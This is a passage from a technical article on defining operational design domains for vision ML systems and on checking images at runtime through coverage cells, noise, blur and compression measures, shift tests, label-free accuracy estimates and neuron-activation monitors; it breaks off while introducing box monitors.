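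Dario and colleagues place the in-distribution set inside the design domain because, they argue, developers should collect data to fit a domain they have already specified. Existing collections do not always fit the specified domain. In the public set of landing images they used, only 7,868 of 12,212 training images (64%) met the limits on position and angle, so they removed the rest before training.

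### From distance and weather to image properties

Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, had defined this runway domain and worked out what it implies for images. They began with ranges for six quantities, including a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a sideways tilt of up to 10 degrees. The geometry of the camera then determines where the runway can appear and how large it is:

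width in pixels = focal length in pixels × width in metres / distance in metres

In images from a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a 45-metre-wide runway spans about 16 pixels at 3 nautical miles (5,556 metres) and 97 pixels at half a nautical mile. Blur that spreads each point over five pixels would hide the runway's markings at the longer distance but leave them visible at the shorter one. A limit on sharpness is therefore hard to set without also stating the distance.

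Weather has no such formula, so Cappi and colleagues suggest translating it into ranges of contrast and brightness and giving a reason for each translation. The ranges have to include all the weather the system supports. Developers also have to specify how often each value occurs, which can differ between airports such as Toulouse and Montreal. A dataset must be complete, meaning that it covers the design domain by stated criteria, and representative, meaning that it also contains each value in the specified proportion.

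The same approach works for the properties that noise, compression and blur affect:

| Everyday condition | Image property | A way to state it |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day, weather | Brightness | average brightness, from 0 to 255 |
| Low light, short exposure | Noise level | standard deviation in flat areas, in brightness levels |
| Focus, movement, dirt on the lens | Sharpness | width of the blur, in pixels |
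| Limited storage or a slow data link | Compression quality | quantisation table and picture size at compression |
| Choice and replacement of hardware | Camera type | camera model, lens and software version |

Measured units matter because severity numbers are not comparable between software packages. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* gives the example of "Gaussian blur", whose five levels depend on settings specific to each package. JPEG quality numbers have the same problem, since programs can use different quantisation tables for the same number. Even the table stored in the file describes only the last save, so a photograph saved at quality 30 and then at 95 carries the table from the second save but still has the damage from the first.

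### Why the first list is usually too short

Developers who write such a list tend to include brightness, or at least time of day, and leave out the other four properties. One likely reason is that the examples in the definitions they start from all concern the scene, whereas noise and compression arise in the camera and the software that processes its images. SAE J3016, the car industry standard that introduced the term "operational design domain", mentions environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, as well as traffic and road features. EASA adapted this definition for aviation, and both versions allow further conditions.

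Cappi and colleagues mention types of sensor noise among the conditions that a vision system's domain should cover, but no version of their runway domain sets a limit on noise, sharpness, compression or camera type. They restricted the domain to clear daylight because their image generator, Google Earth Studio, could not simulate bad weather or realistic night scenes, although they later added a second generator that could. The record for each synthetic image gives the airport, runway, time of day, and the aircraft's position and angle. Developers who rely on such records cannot sort the images by an unrecorded property, and they may not notice the omission because mildly degraded pictures look normal.

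It is more reliable to start from the ways a camera can go wrong. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) does this for cars. From an existing list of thirty causes of camera degradation, Shahbeigi and colleagues keep those that change the brightness or position of pixels, and give each a few states. Their table has 22 causes in five groups: manufacturing differences, ageing, use, environment, and interaction with the rest of the car. A scratched lens, for example, can be normal, "low" (tolerable for the network) or "high" (bad enough to impair detection).

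Safety requirements then refer to these states. One example requires the system to locate pedestrians correctly from 50 metres away under all the conditions in a given row of the table. The proposal is at an early stage, and the researchers have not tested it on a network. The table has no separate entry for compression. It also defines the states of the scratched lens by how well the network performs, so they could change with every new network. Defining them by a measured width of blur would avoid this problem.

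### Counting images in cells

Once every property has a range, developers can divide each range into levels. A cell is a combination of one level from each property, such as "dark, noisy, sharp, lightly compressed, phone camera". Developers then count the validation images in each cell and report the network's accuracy on them.

This can reveal failures that don't show in an overall score. Suppose a validation set has 9,800 bright, clean pictures and 200 dark, noisy ones. If the network is right on 96% of the first group and 46% of the second, its overall accuracy is still 95%. Shen and colleagues used a simple version of this method, with a single property, to find that ImageNet-C leaves much of the range of visual change untested.

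The number of cells grows quickly. Five properties with four levels each give 4⁵ = 1,024 cells. To see how many images a cell needs, suppose the network makes no errors on n independent images from it. If the true error rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives an upper limit for the error rate with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

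With 300 images and no errors, the limit is about 1%. One error raises it to about 1.6%. Filling all 1,024 cells would take 307,200 images, six times the size of the ImageNet validation set.

Some cells would still pass by luck. If the true error rate were exactly 1% in every cell, about 50 of the 1,024 would show no errors in 300 images. To be 95% confident that the limit holds in every cell, developers would need about 990 error-free images per cell, or about a million in total.

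The images also have to be independent, as for any validation score. Dario and colleagues used 1,458 validation images, which show only five runways. Because pictures of the same runway are so similar, the team kept them together when splitting the data.

Developers who accept a higher error rate can get useful results from fewer images. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points with 300 images and about 8 points with 50. Even 50 images are enough to find a cell where accuracy has fallen to 46%.

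### Removing cells that do not matter

A large collection can leave most cells empty. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) counted the occupied cells for a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Its inputs are numbers such as relative altitude, so its cells are easier to define than cells for images. The 1.97 million records from earlier simulations fell into only 6,455 of 192,000 cells (3.36%), an average of roughly 300 records per occupied cell.

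They then removed cells that could not lead to a collision. With t seconds left until the aircraft are closest, a conflict is possible only if their difference in altitude is at most

100 feet + 53.3 feet per second × t

where 100 feet is the separation that counts as a near miss and 53.3 feet per second is the fastest possible climb or descent. At 6 seconds the limit is 420 feet, so they could drop every cell with a larger difference. They also dropped cases where the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 cells, of which the records covered 2,001, or 2.62%. The program lists the empty cells so that developers can create simulations to fill them.

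Physics justifies this 60% reduction, but Stefani and colleagues had already made a much larger one. They cut the 55,296,000 cells given by the full set of inputs to 192,000 by ignoring the system's previous advice and assuming that the other aircraft flies level. Their result therefore provides no evidence about encounters with a climbing aircraft. Developers of an image system could make similar cuts, for instance by leaving out low compression quality for a camera that stores only uncompressed files, but they would need a sound reason for each one.

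Stefani and colleagues count a cell as covered if it contains at least one record. They acknowledge that this shows only that someone tested the system there, not that it behaved correctly. Coverage can therefore be 100% even if accuracy is poor in many cells, so the report should also give the accuracy and the number of images.

### Testing pairs of properties

Pairwise coverage requires every combination of two levels from different properties, but not every combination of all five. Five properties form ten pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, for a total of 160. Each image covers ten of these combinations, one for each pair. A well-chosen set of 16 cells covers all 160, so 300 images in each of these cells would take 4,800 images instead of 307,200.

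Pairs of degradations are worth testing because they can do more harm together than separately. *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) tested three object detectors and found that small to moderate degradation did not cause a sudden breakdown. Failures were most consistent when severe blur and severe noise coincided. Accuracy then fell further than with either alone, which a test that varied one property at a time would have missed. The detectors also responded irregularly to each property, so good results at two levels do not guarantee a good result between them.

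Pairwise coverage can miss a failure that requires three conditions, such as darkness, noise and heavy compression together. The 16 cells contain only a quarter of the three-way combinations. They also don't reflect how often each combination occurs in use, so the average accuracy over them does not estimate how often the system will be right.

### Weighting cells by how often they occur

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) addresses this second problem by giving every cell a probability. The paper shows why the probabilities are needed with the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while a tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. In Germany, where there are about three dogs for every four cats, the accuracy would be 90.7%.

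The correction is a weighted average,

accuracy in use = Σ P(cell) × accuracy in that cell

where P(cell) is the share of images in use that belong to the cell. In the earlier example, dark, noisy pictures made up 2% of the validation set and the network scored 95%. If they make up 20% of the pictures in use, its accuracy there is 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 46% = 86%. The estimate also becomes less certain, because a fifth of it now depends on only 200 images. Its margin of error grows from about 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points.

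Specifying and updating a thousand probabilities by hand is impractical. In Wiesbrock's method, developers specify how often each level of a property occurs and how the properties depend on each other, for instance that noise increases as scenes get darker. An algorithm then computes the probability of each combination. Developers can use these probabilities to draw test cases or to reweight existing results.

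This approach needs far fewer images because it estimates one overall error rate. Wiesbrock gives the formula

n ≥ ( z(α) √(p(1 − p)) + z(β) √(p₀(1 − p₀)) )² / (p₀ − p)²

where p₀ is the highest acceptable error rate, p is the rate that developers expect, and α and β are the accepted risks of the two possible wrong conclusions. For a risk of 5%, z is 1.645. With p₀ = 1% and p = 0.5%, about 3,130 images are enough, however many cells there are.

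That is an average of three images for each of 1,024 cells, so a serious failure in a rare cell could easily go unnoticed. Wiesbrock gives the example of a system that detects people on railway tracks. It could meet its overall target while missing people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin, so he requires separate tests for each group. The same reasoning applies to dark or blurred images if errors on them are dangerous. Developers can collect extra images for such cells, report the accuracy in each, and calculate the overall rate as a weighted average.

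The choice of properties is also a matter of judgement. Ideally, developers would keep dividing cells until the network was equally likely to fail on any image within a cell. By this standard, a cell labelled only "clear daylight" is too broad if the network fails more often on its noisy images than on its clean ones. Wiesbrock admits that this ideal is hardly achievable in practice, but argues that a rough model is better than none.

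### What aviation and car standards require

As of late 2026, European aviation guidance calls for much of this but does not prescribe a method. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 separates the operational domain of a whole system from the more detailed operational design domain (ODD) of its machine-learning component, because a description of the whole system is too coarse for selecting data. One of the paper's expected ways to show compliance is "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set", with the necessary completeness and representativeness, but Stefani and colleagues point out that it does not specify how to demonstrate the necessary level. An earlier report by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace proposed counting examples in subdivisions of the domain. According to Stefani and colleagues, the report did not specify how fine the subdivisions should be, and coverage was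 judged by eye in its case study.

The concept paper is not binding, but EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects. In June, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue that extends the guidance to more advanced automation, and it accepted comments until 12 August. It has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists questions for regulators to ask developers, including where the boundaries of the intended domain lie, what the system should not be used for, and how the operator will detect changes in the data after deployment.

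ED-324, an industry standard for certifying aircraft products that contain AI, is also unfinished. EUROCAE (2026), the European body developing it with the engineering association SAE, listed it as under development in its latest annual report. Cappi and colleagues' account of the drafts suggests that the standard will require developers to specify the ranges and, where applicable, the distributions of a component's input parameters.

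For cars, Cappi and colleagues describe ISO 34503, a standard for defining the design domain of an automated driving system. It distinguishes this domain from the target operational domain, the full range of real conditions a vehicle may meet. Designers are responsible for ensuring the system operates only inside its design domain and switches off elsewhere. To apply this limit to image quality, the vehicle has to measure noise, sharpness and compression while driving.

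## Checking incoming images, singly and in batches

A program that measures noise, sharpness and compression in a new picture must estimate them from that picture alone, because it has no clean original for comparison.

### Sharpness and noise

The usual sharpness score starts with a Laplacian filter, which compares each pixel's brightness with that of its four neighbours:

L = (sum of the four neighbours' brightness) − 4 × (the pixel's own brightness)

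The score is the variance of L over the whole picture. *Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL* (2026) uses it to look for excess detail in generated images. L is large at sharp edges and near zero in smooth areas, so blur lowers the score. But the score also depends on the scene. Stripes that repeat every four pixels and rise and fall by A brightness levels give a score of 2A². A hedge with A = 20 scores 800, and a 1-pixel Gaussian blur reduces this to 68. A sharp plaster wall with A = 2 scores 8, so any threshold that rejects the blurred hedge also rejects the sharp wall.

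Noise causes the opposite mistake. Independent noise with standard deviation σ adds 20σ² to the score, which is 2,000 for σ = 10, so a blurred, grainy photo of a hedge scores higher than a sharp, clean one.

The score works well when the scene stays the same. *Discovery of spontaneous mesoscopic strain waves in nematic domains* (2025) describes repeated X-ray images of one sample, some blurred by compressor vibration. The researchers used the variance and the maximum of the filter's output to pick the sharpest image, and confirmed on several datasets that this worked. A factory camera that photographs the same part all day is a similar case.

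*Edges Before Embeddings* (Tran Thanh, 2026) reports that the score takes less than a millisecond to compute. As an alternative, Tran Thanh trained a small network on pairs of sharp and motion-blurred video frames, with the Laplacian output as an extra input. It labels each image "sharp", "blurred" or, when its confidence is below 60%, "uncertain". One pass takes about 7 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The most accurate version averages results from five image sizes and takes about 35 milliseconds. Excluding the frames it labelled uncertain, it was right on 98.1% of new frames from the same collection. Tran Thanh tested only motion blur, and he expects that the network will also mistake some smooth, sharp scenes for blurred ones.

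To estimate noise, a program can cut the picture into 8×8 patches, compute the standard deviation of brightness in each, and average the lowest values. These come from the flattest patches, where most of the variation should be noise. Like the Laplacian, this takes a few operations per pixel. Averaging only the lowest values makes the estimate too low, so the program needs a correction factor. In a completely flat picture with noise of σ = 12, for example, the lowest tenth of the values average about 10.1.

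Estimating noise from an image's flattest patches gives too high a value for a picture of gravel, which has texture everywhere. If the texture in those patches has a standard deviation of 9, the estimate for noise of 12 is √(12² + 9²) = 15. The estimate is too low for an overexposed sky, because most of its pixels stay at 255 whatever the noise.

JPEG compression also hides noise. Noise with σ = 12 gives each of a block's 64 coefficients a standard deviation of 12, but at quality 50 the encoder rounds the highest-frequency coefficient to zero unless its magnitude exceeds 49.5. The program then reports less noise than the sensor added. This lower estimate can be misleading, since Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network did much worse on noisy pictures after light compression.

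### Compression and camera data

A JPEG file contains its quantisation tables, so a program can read the step sizes without decoding the picture. Many files also record the camera model and exposure time. But the tables describe only the last save, and converting the picture to PNG or another format removes them while leaving the block edges in the pixels. Editing software can also delete or rewrite the camera data, so a program should treat missing data as unknown rather than as a pass.

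File size is no more reliable. In *Deep Learning-based Compression Detection for explainable Face Image Quality Assessment*, Jonientz, Merkle and colleagues (2025) discuss a draft international standard that suggests dividing a picture's file size by its uncompressed size. A colour picture of 1,000×1,000 pixels takes 3 megabytes uncompressed, so a 150-kilobyte JPEG has a ratio of 5%. Converting the JPEG to PNG raises the ratio without repairing the damage. Pictures with the same ratio can also have different amounts of damage, because they differ in how much fine detail they contain.

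Jonientz and colleagues therefore trained a small network to detect compression from the pixels. They made about 3 million compressed versions of 48,000 face photographs, using JPEG and the newer JPEG 2000, and trained the network to predict how far each version differed from its original. They then set the detection threshold so that the network missed compressed pictures at the same rate as it wrongly flagged uncompressed ones. For JPEG, that rate was 0.9%. It rose to 1.4% on a test set in which about half the pictures had been rotated before compression and rotated back afterwards, which tilts the block edges. The JPEG test pictures had quality settings of 20 to 70, so these error rates do not apply to milder compression.

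### General quality scores and autoencoders

Other programs give one score for overall quality. BRISQUE rescales each pixel using the average and spread of nearby pixels. In undamaged photographs the rescaled values follow a bell-shaped distribution, and noise and blur change its shape. BRISQUE turns the shape into a score fitted to human ratings. NIQE doesn't use ratings. It computes similar statistics and measures how far they are from those of undamaged photographs. MUSIQ is a transformer trained on human ratings. Tran Thanh lists times of about 10 milliseconds for BRISQUE, 20 for NIQE, and 50 for MUSIQ on a graphics processor.

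A score fitted to human ratings can miss damage that affects a network's answers. The experiments with learned JPEG tables showed that networks can benefit from fine detail that people see poorly, and a picture may lose such detail without looking worse. An operator also cannot tell from a single score whether to clean the lens or add light.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the picture from it. Developers train it only on ordinary images from the tested domain and then measure how badly it rebuilds each new image x:

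error = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

where f is the compressing half and g the rebuilding half. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) states the premise, which is that such a network rebuilds normal patterns more accurately than abnormal ones. It also warns that powerful autoencoders sometimes rebuild unfamiliar inputs well. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that this can happen even with inputs outside the range of the training data, so that obvious anomalies go undetected.

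Checking an autoencoder's reconstruction error will probably miss blur. Suppose the autoencoder rebuilds coarse patterns perfectly and loses all fine detail, so its error per pixel equals the variance of that detail. A sharp picture whose detail has a variance of 100 then has an error of 100. Noise with σ = 10 raises the error to nearly 200, while blur that leaves 29% of the detail's contrast lowers it to about 8. An alarm for high errors would flag the noisy picture but not the blurred one, which would score as more normal than the sharp one. A second alarm for low errors would flag the blurred picture but also reject sharp pictures of plain walls. The check also requires running a second network on every image and retraining it whenever the tested domain changes.

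### Setting thresholds from validation images

The simplest way to set a threshold is to compute the score for every validation image and choose the value that 1% of the scores exceed. With 1,000 images, only ten scores lie beyond the threshold, and the true rejection rate for similar images could be from about 0.5% to 1.7%. With 10,000 images, the range narrows to 0.8% to 1.2%.

False rejections add up across checks. If five independent checks each reject 1% of good images, together they reject

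1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

or 490 of every 10,000. To keep the total at 1%, each check could reject only 0.2%, and more damaged images would pass. Real checks overlap, since a plain wall can fail both the sharpness check and an autoencoder's lower limit. The total can therefore be anywhere from 1%, if all five reject the same images, to 5%, if they never do. Developers can measure it by running all the checks on the validation images.

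When damage is rare, most rejected images are good ones. Suppose 20 of 10,000 images are damaged, and a check catches 95% of them while rejecting 1% of the undamaged ones. It rejects 19 damaged images and about 100 good ones.

A threshold set this way identifies unusual images, which the network does not necessarily get wrong. To link the threshold to accuracy, developers can add known amounts of noise or blur to labelled validation images and set it where accuracy falls below the required level. This works only if the validation images are hard enough. Tran Thanh's blur detector had a perfect score on its validation frames, and thresholds tuned on them did not work on other pictures. He recommends setting the threshold on a small sample of images from actual use.

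Thresholds should also be tested on kinds of damage that were not used to choose them. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) did this for alarms that use a model's outputs. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on shifted and unshifted data, where guessing scores 0.5. An alarm based on the highest class score reached 0.94, while one based on how consistent the model's answers are under small changes reached 0.72.

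### Comparing a batch with the validation images

Hodge and colleagues mention camera mounts that degrade and vibrate more as one cause of covariate shift. Such a shift can be too small to notice in any one picture. For example, suppose the measured noise averages 3.0 brightness levels, with a standard deviation of 1.0 between pictures, and the average then rises to 3.3. A threshold that rejected 1% of the old pictures rejects only 2.1% of the new ones. But the average of 400 new pictures has a standard error of 0.05, so the rise is six standard errors and easy to detect in the batch.

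A two-sample test asks whether two sets of measurements could plausibly come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest gap between their cumulative distributions:

Z = max over z of | F_old(z) − F_new(z) |

where F(z) is the share of pictures with a measurement of at most z. In the noise example, the underlying gap is about 0.12. With 400 new pictures and a very large reference set, chance alone produces a gap above 0.068 in only 5% of tests. To test K measurements at once, developers commonly divide the 5% by K, which is called the Bonferroni correction.

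Testing measurements one at a time can miss a change in how they relate to each other, for example if noise starts to appear in bright pictures instead of dark ones. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole lists of measurements:

MMD² = average similarity among old pictures + average similarity among new pictures − 2 × average similarity between old and new

The similarity of two lists x and x′ is usually exp(−‖x − x′‖²/s), where s sets the scale. The difference between the old and new pictures, computed from these similarities, is close to zero if nothing has changed. To find out how large this difference can get by chance, the program repeatedly shuffles the old and new pictures together and recomputes it.

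A third method is to train a classifier on half of each set to tell old pictures from new ones, then test it on the other half. If nothing has changed, it should be right about 50% of the time. With 200 test pictures, an accuracy of 57% would be significant at the 5% level. The classifier also shows which pictures are most typical of the new batch, but each comparison requires training a new one.

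Finally, developers can test the outputs that the guarded model already computes. They can apply KS tests to the class scores or a chi-squared test to the number of times the model predicts each label.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared these methods on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. It simulated ten kinds of shift, including noise, rotation and missing classes, and most of these affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the batch. The next table shows how often each test detected a shift at a significance level of 5%, averaged over all the simulated shifts.

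| Test | 10 images (%) | 100 images (%) | 1,000 images (%) | 10,000 images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on the model's class scores | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| KS on raw pixels | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14 | 28 | 55 | not run |
| MMD on the output of an untrained encoder | 20 | 43 | 61 | not run |
| Chi-squared on predicted labels | 3 | 22 | 46 | 57 |
| Classifier for old and new pictures | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |

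KS tests on the class scores worked best overall. They detected Gaussian noise with σ = 100 in 63% of runs with 100 images and in every run with 10,000. For σ = 10, the rates were 13% and 37%, and for σ = 1 they were 3% and 10%. Class scores change only if the model responds to the noise, so a KS test on noise measured in flat patches would probably have detected noise with σ = 10 using far fewer images.

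Almansour and Tonguz (2026) used much smaller batches in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*. A ResNet-18 trained on one collection of aerial photographs was 98.2% accurate on new pictures from that collection and 84.4% accurate on pictures from another. Batch tests on the network's embeddings generally detected the shift better as the batches grew from 16 to 64 pictures, but one relative of the KS test already had a high detection rate with 16. Six scores for single pictures were much weaker, ranking a random picture from the other collection as more unusual than a random familiar one only 71% to 77% of the time. Batches can take too long to collect in urgent situations, because a camera that takes one picture a minute needs over an hour to collect 64.

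The batch detection rates cover only shifted batches, so a test that always raised an alarm would score 100%. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) added artificial changes to a table of 137.5 million rows from an online shop. Their KS test raised an alarm for every batch, changed or not, because the table included identifier columns, whose values differed between the two samples anyway. File numbers and capture times would cause the same problem with images.

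MMD did better in the same study, detecting 80.4% of batches with strong changes and raising false alarms on 3.2% of unchanged batches. The standard version compares every pair of items, about 200 million pairs for 10,000 old and 10,000 new pictures. Pullu and colleagues instead converted each item into 200 random wave features and compared the averages, which would require 4 million feature values for the same pictures. Their version could not reliably detect the weakest changes, which altered less than 0.6% of the labels.

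*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that standard two-sample tests assume independent data, which neighbouring video frames are not. A batch of 400 frames from a car in one tunnel may raise an alarm simply because they all come from that tunnel. Frequent testing also makes false alarms more likely. If the results are independent, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate that runs every hour has a 71% chance of at least one false alarm a day.

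### Why a detected shift may be harmless

A test that uses more pictures can detect smaller differences. With a million new pictures and a very large reference set, a KS gap of 0.0014 triggers an alarm at the 5% level. Such a difference can be real without affecting the network's accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues found two harmless shifts that statistical tests detected. In the first, a classifier had learned to recognise objects photographed from one side, and the new pictures showed the same objects from the other side, but accuracy did not fall. The second was between the original training and test sets of MNIST, which should have been divided at random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set.

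Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, propose reproducing the observed change using labelled data and measuring the model's accuracy on that data. For noisy pictures, this would mean adding the measured noise to validation images. But the same change in measurements can have different causes. Average sharpness may fall because a lens has slipped out of focus or because more pictures show the sky, and blurring the validation images reproduces only the first case.

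Another solution is to label a few new pictures. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling those that the classifier for old and new pictures most confidently identifies as new, and checking the model's accuracy on them. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many labels guessed by a second network:

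estimated error = apparent error on unlabelled pictures + (true error − apparent error on labelled pictures)

Apparent error is how often the model disagrees with the second network. Suppose the labelled pictures have a true error of 20% and an apparent error of 14%. If the apparent error on the unlabelled pictures is 12%, the estimated true error is 12 + (20 − 14) = 18%. The monitor raises an alarm only when there is enough statistical evidence that the average error since the start exceeds the original error by more than a chosen tolerance.

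Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 pictures with gradually increasing Gaussian noise, using one labelled and 15 unlabelled pictures per step. The average error passed the limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm around step 760, a monitor that used only the labelled pictures raised one around step 800, and a monitor without labels never did. The researchers allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, and allowing a smaller chance would delay the alarms.

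*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a monitor that provably detects harmful shifts without using labels, but the proof depends on assumptions about the shift and the true labels.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Without labels, the simplest estimate of a model's accuracy is its average confidence, which is usually too high. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) compare several corrections in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. One, called difference of confidences, measures how far average confidence exceeds accuracy on the validation images and subtracts that gap from the average confidence on new images. If a model has 95% average confidence and 90% accuracy on validation images, the gap is 5 points, so an average confidence of 85% on a new batch gives an estimated accuracy of 80%.

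Average thresholded confidence estimates accuracy on new images as the share whose confidence exceeds a threshold. The method sets this threshold so that the share of validation images above it equals the validation accuracy. For example, if validation accuracy is 90% and 90% of the validation images have a confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 74% of the new images exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 74%.

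Li and colleagues tested these methods on 190 corrupted versions of CIFAR data and on skin-lesion pictures from seven other collections. The estimates were off by an average of 10.4 percentage points with difference of confidences and 4.4 with average thresholded confidence. Setting a separate threshold for each predicted class reduced the error of average thresholded confidence to 3.5 points, and combining several methods gave an error of 3.1.

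The errors were much larger when the mix of classes changed. Li and colleagues trained a model on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes had up to 100 times as many pictures as others. When they tested it on only the two rarest classes, the standard estimates were wrong by an average of 27.0 points. Correcting each class separately reduced the average error only to 21.7 points.

As an extreme example, suppose 95% of a model's "cat" answers are correct on the validation images because lynxes are rare there. A new batch contains only lynxes, and the model calls them all "cat" with its usual confidence. The methods above would all estimate an accuracy of about 95%, but the true accuracy is zero.

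Li and colleagues conclude that, without labels, no method can guarantee a correct estimate for every possible shift. Their own method assumes that confidence relates to accuracy in the same way on the new images, and it works best if the labelling rules, the population and the mix of classes also stay the same. Noise and compression can break the link between confidence and accuracy even when the population and the mix of classes are unchanged. Dense fog broke this link in Fauzan and Surya's tests, where models remained confident even when their accuracy was no better than chance.

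Other evidence suggests that these estimates tend to be too optimistic. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) found that existing methods that use labelled data from the original source overestimate accuracy on data from a new one. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an earlier finding that confidence-based estimates get worse under natural shifts. Some methods instead estimate accuracy from the size of the shift, assuming that larger shifts do more harm, but *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) describes this relationship as often inconsistent. The vision-language models that lost more accuracy under the mildest glass blur than under the strongest are an example.

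For severe shifts, Li and colleagues recommend checking the estimate on a small labelled sample. With 100 labelled pictures and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 points. That is too large to confirm a loss of 3 points, but small enough to detect an estimate that is wrong by 27 points.

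## Checking neuron activations against those seen in validation

An image can pass separate checks on noise, sharpness and compression and still affect a network in a way that no tested image did, for example because it has two mild kinds of damage at once. Activation monitors check for such cases. Developers run reference images through the network, record the activations in one or more layers and store a summary of them. In use, the monitor compares each new image's activations with the summary and flags the image if they differ too much. Developers don't have to list every kind of damage in advance, and the check usually takes little extra computation because the network computes the activations anyway.

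### Training or validation images as the reference

Validation images are the better reference for deciding whether a test score applies to a new image, because the score was measured on them. Most published monitors use training images instead, because these are plentiful and the aim is often to find out whether the network has learned from anything similar. But accuracy on training images is poor evidence of accuracy on new ones. In *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019), networks trained on CIFAR-10 were right on 99% of the training images but on only 71% to 95% of the test images, depending on the number of classes.

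The methods work with either kind. Henzinger and colleagues state that the reference doesn't have to be the training set, and in one experiment they added test images to it. False alarms disappeared, but this was certain in advance because they counted false alarms on the same test images, and their monitor can never reject an image used to build it. The monitor also usually detected about as many unfamiliar objects as before, which is more informative because a larger reference could have made it miss more of them.

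Developers who use validation images should therefore split them into three parts: one to build the reference, another to set the alarm threshold and a third to measure false alarms. This leaves fewer images for each purpose, but some monitors need only about a thousand reference images. Leaving out images that the network gets wrong also helps, as Henzinger and colleagues found that their monitor then missed fewer problems.

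### On/off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, reduce each activation to a single bit. Their monitor works as follows:

1. Choose a layer near the output whose neurons apply max(0, ·). Neurons there tend to respond to larger features of an object.
2. Run labelled reference images through the network. For each image that the network classifies correctly, write 1 for every neuron with a positive activation and 0 for the others.
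3. Store this pattern in the set for the image's class.
4. Choose a tolerance, which is the number of neurons that may differ. The number of positions at which two patterns differ is their Hamming distance.
5. For a new image, look up the set for the class that the network predicts. Raise an alarm if no stored pattern is within the tolerance.

Suppose the layer has five neurons and the stored patterns for "water bottle" are 01101 and 01001. A new image that the network classifies as "water bottle" has activations of 0.3, 1.8, 0, 0 and 2.2, so its pattern is 11001. This pattern differs from the first stored pattern in two positions and from the second in one. The monitor raises an alarm if the tolerance is zero but not if it is one.

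The tolerance matters more in larger layers. For a layer of 40 neurons, the number of patterns within two flips of a stored one is

1 + 40 + (40 × 39) / 2 = 821

If up to two of the 40 neurons may flip, the monitor accepts 821 patterns for each stored one: the pattern itself, 40 with one flip and 780 with two. It remains selective because 40 neurons have about 1.1 trillion possible patterns. With 6,000 stored patterns for a class, it would accept at most 4.9 million, or about one in 220,000 of those possible. Allowing a third flip would add another 9,880 patterns for each stored one.

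Cheng and colleagues built their sets from training images and used validation images only to choose the tolerance. The next table shows their results for a 40-neuron layer in a network that reads handwritten digits and gets 1.19% of validation images wrong. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Flips allowed | Images flagged (%) | Flagged images that the network got wrong (%) | Share of all errors flagged (%) |
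|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66 | 10.70 | 69 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 21.89 | 37 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 31.66 | 16 |

They increased the tolerance until an alarm was likely to mean an error. A tolerance of two flips is best by that standard, but it misses 84% of the errors. A developer who considers missed errors worse than false alarms would choose a smaller tolerance.

The memory needed to store activation patterns limits which layers can be monitored. Cheng and colleagues store the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of yes/no choices that is quick to search but practical only up to about 200 neurons. For larger layers, they monitor only the neurons that most influence the class score. Henzinger and colleagues ran out of memory, with 8 gigabytes available, trying to build such a diagram for a layer of 84 neurons.

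*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes a later method that stores the patterns in an ordinary array and compares them on a graphics processor. A pattern of 2,048 bits takes 256 bytes, so 50,000 patterns would fit in 13 megabytes. In ResNet-50, however, each number in the embedding is an average over 49 positions and is seldom exactly zero, so the boundary between "on" and "off" has to be a value other than zero, such as a percentile of the reference activations.

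### Value ranges

An on/off pattern treats activations of 0.1 and 50 alike. A box monitor instead stores the range of each neuron j:

L(j) = lowest reference activation − δ

U(j) = highest reference activation + δ

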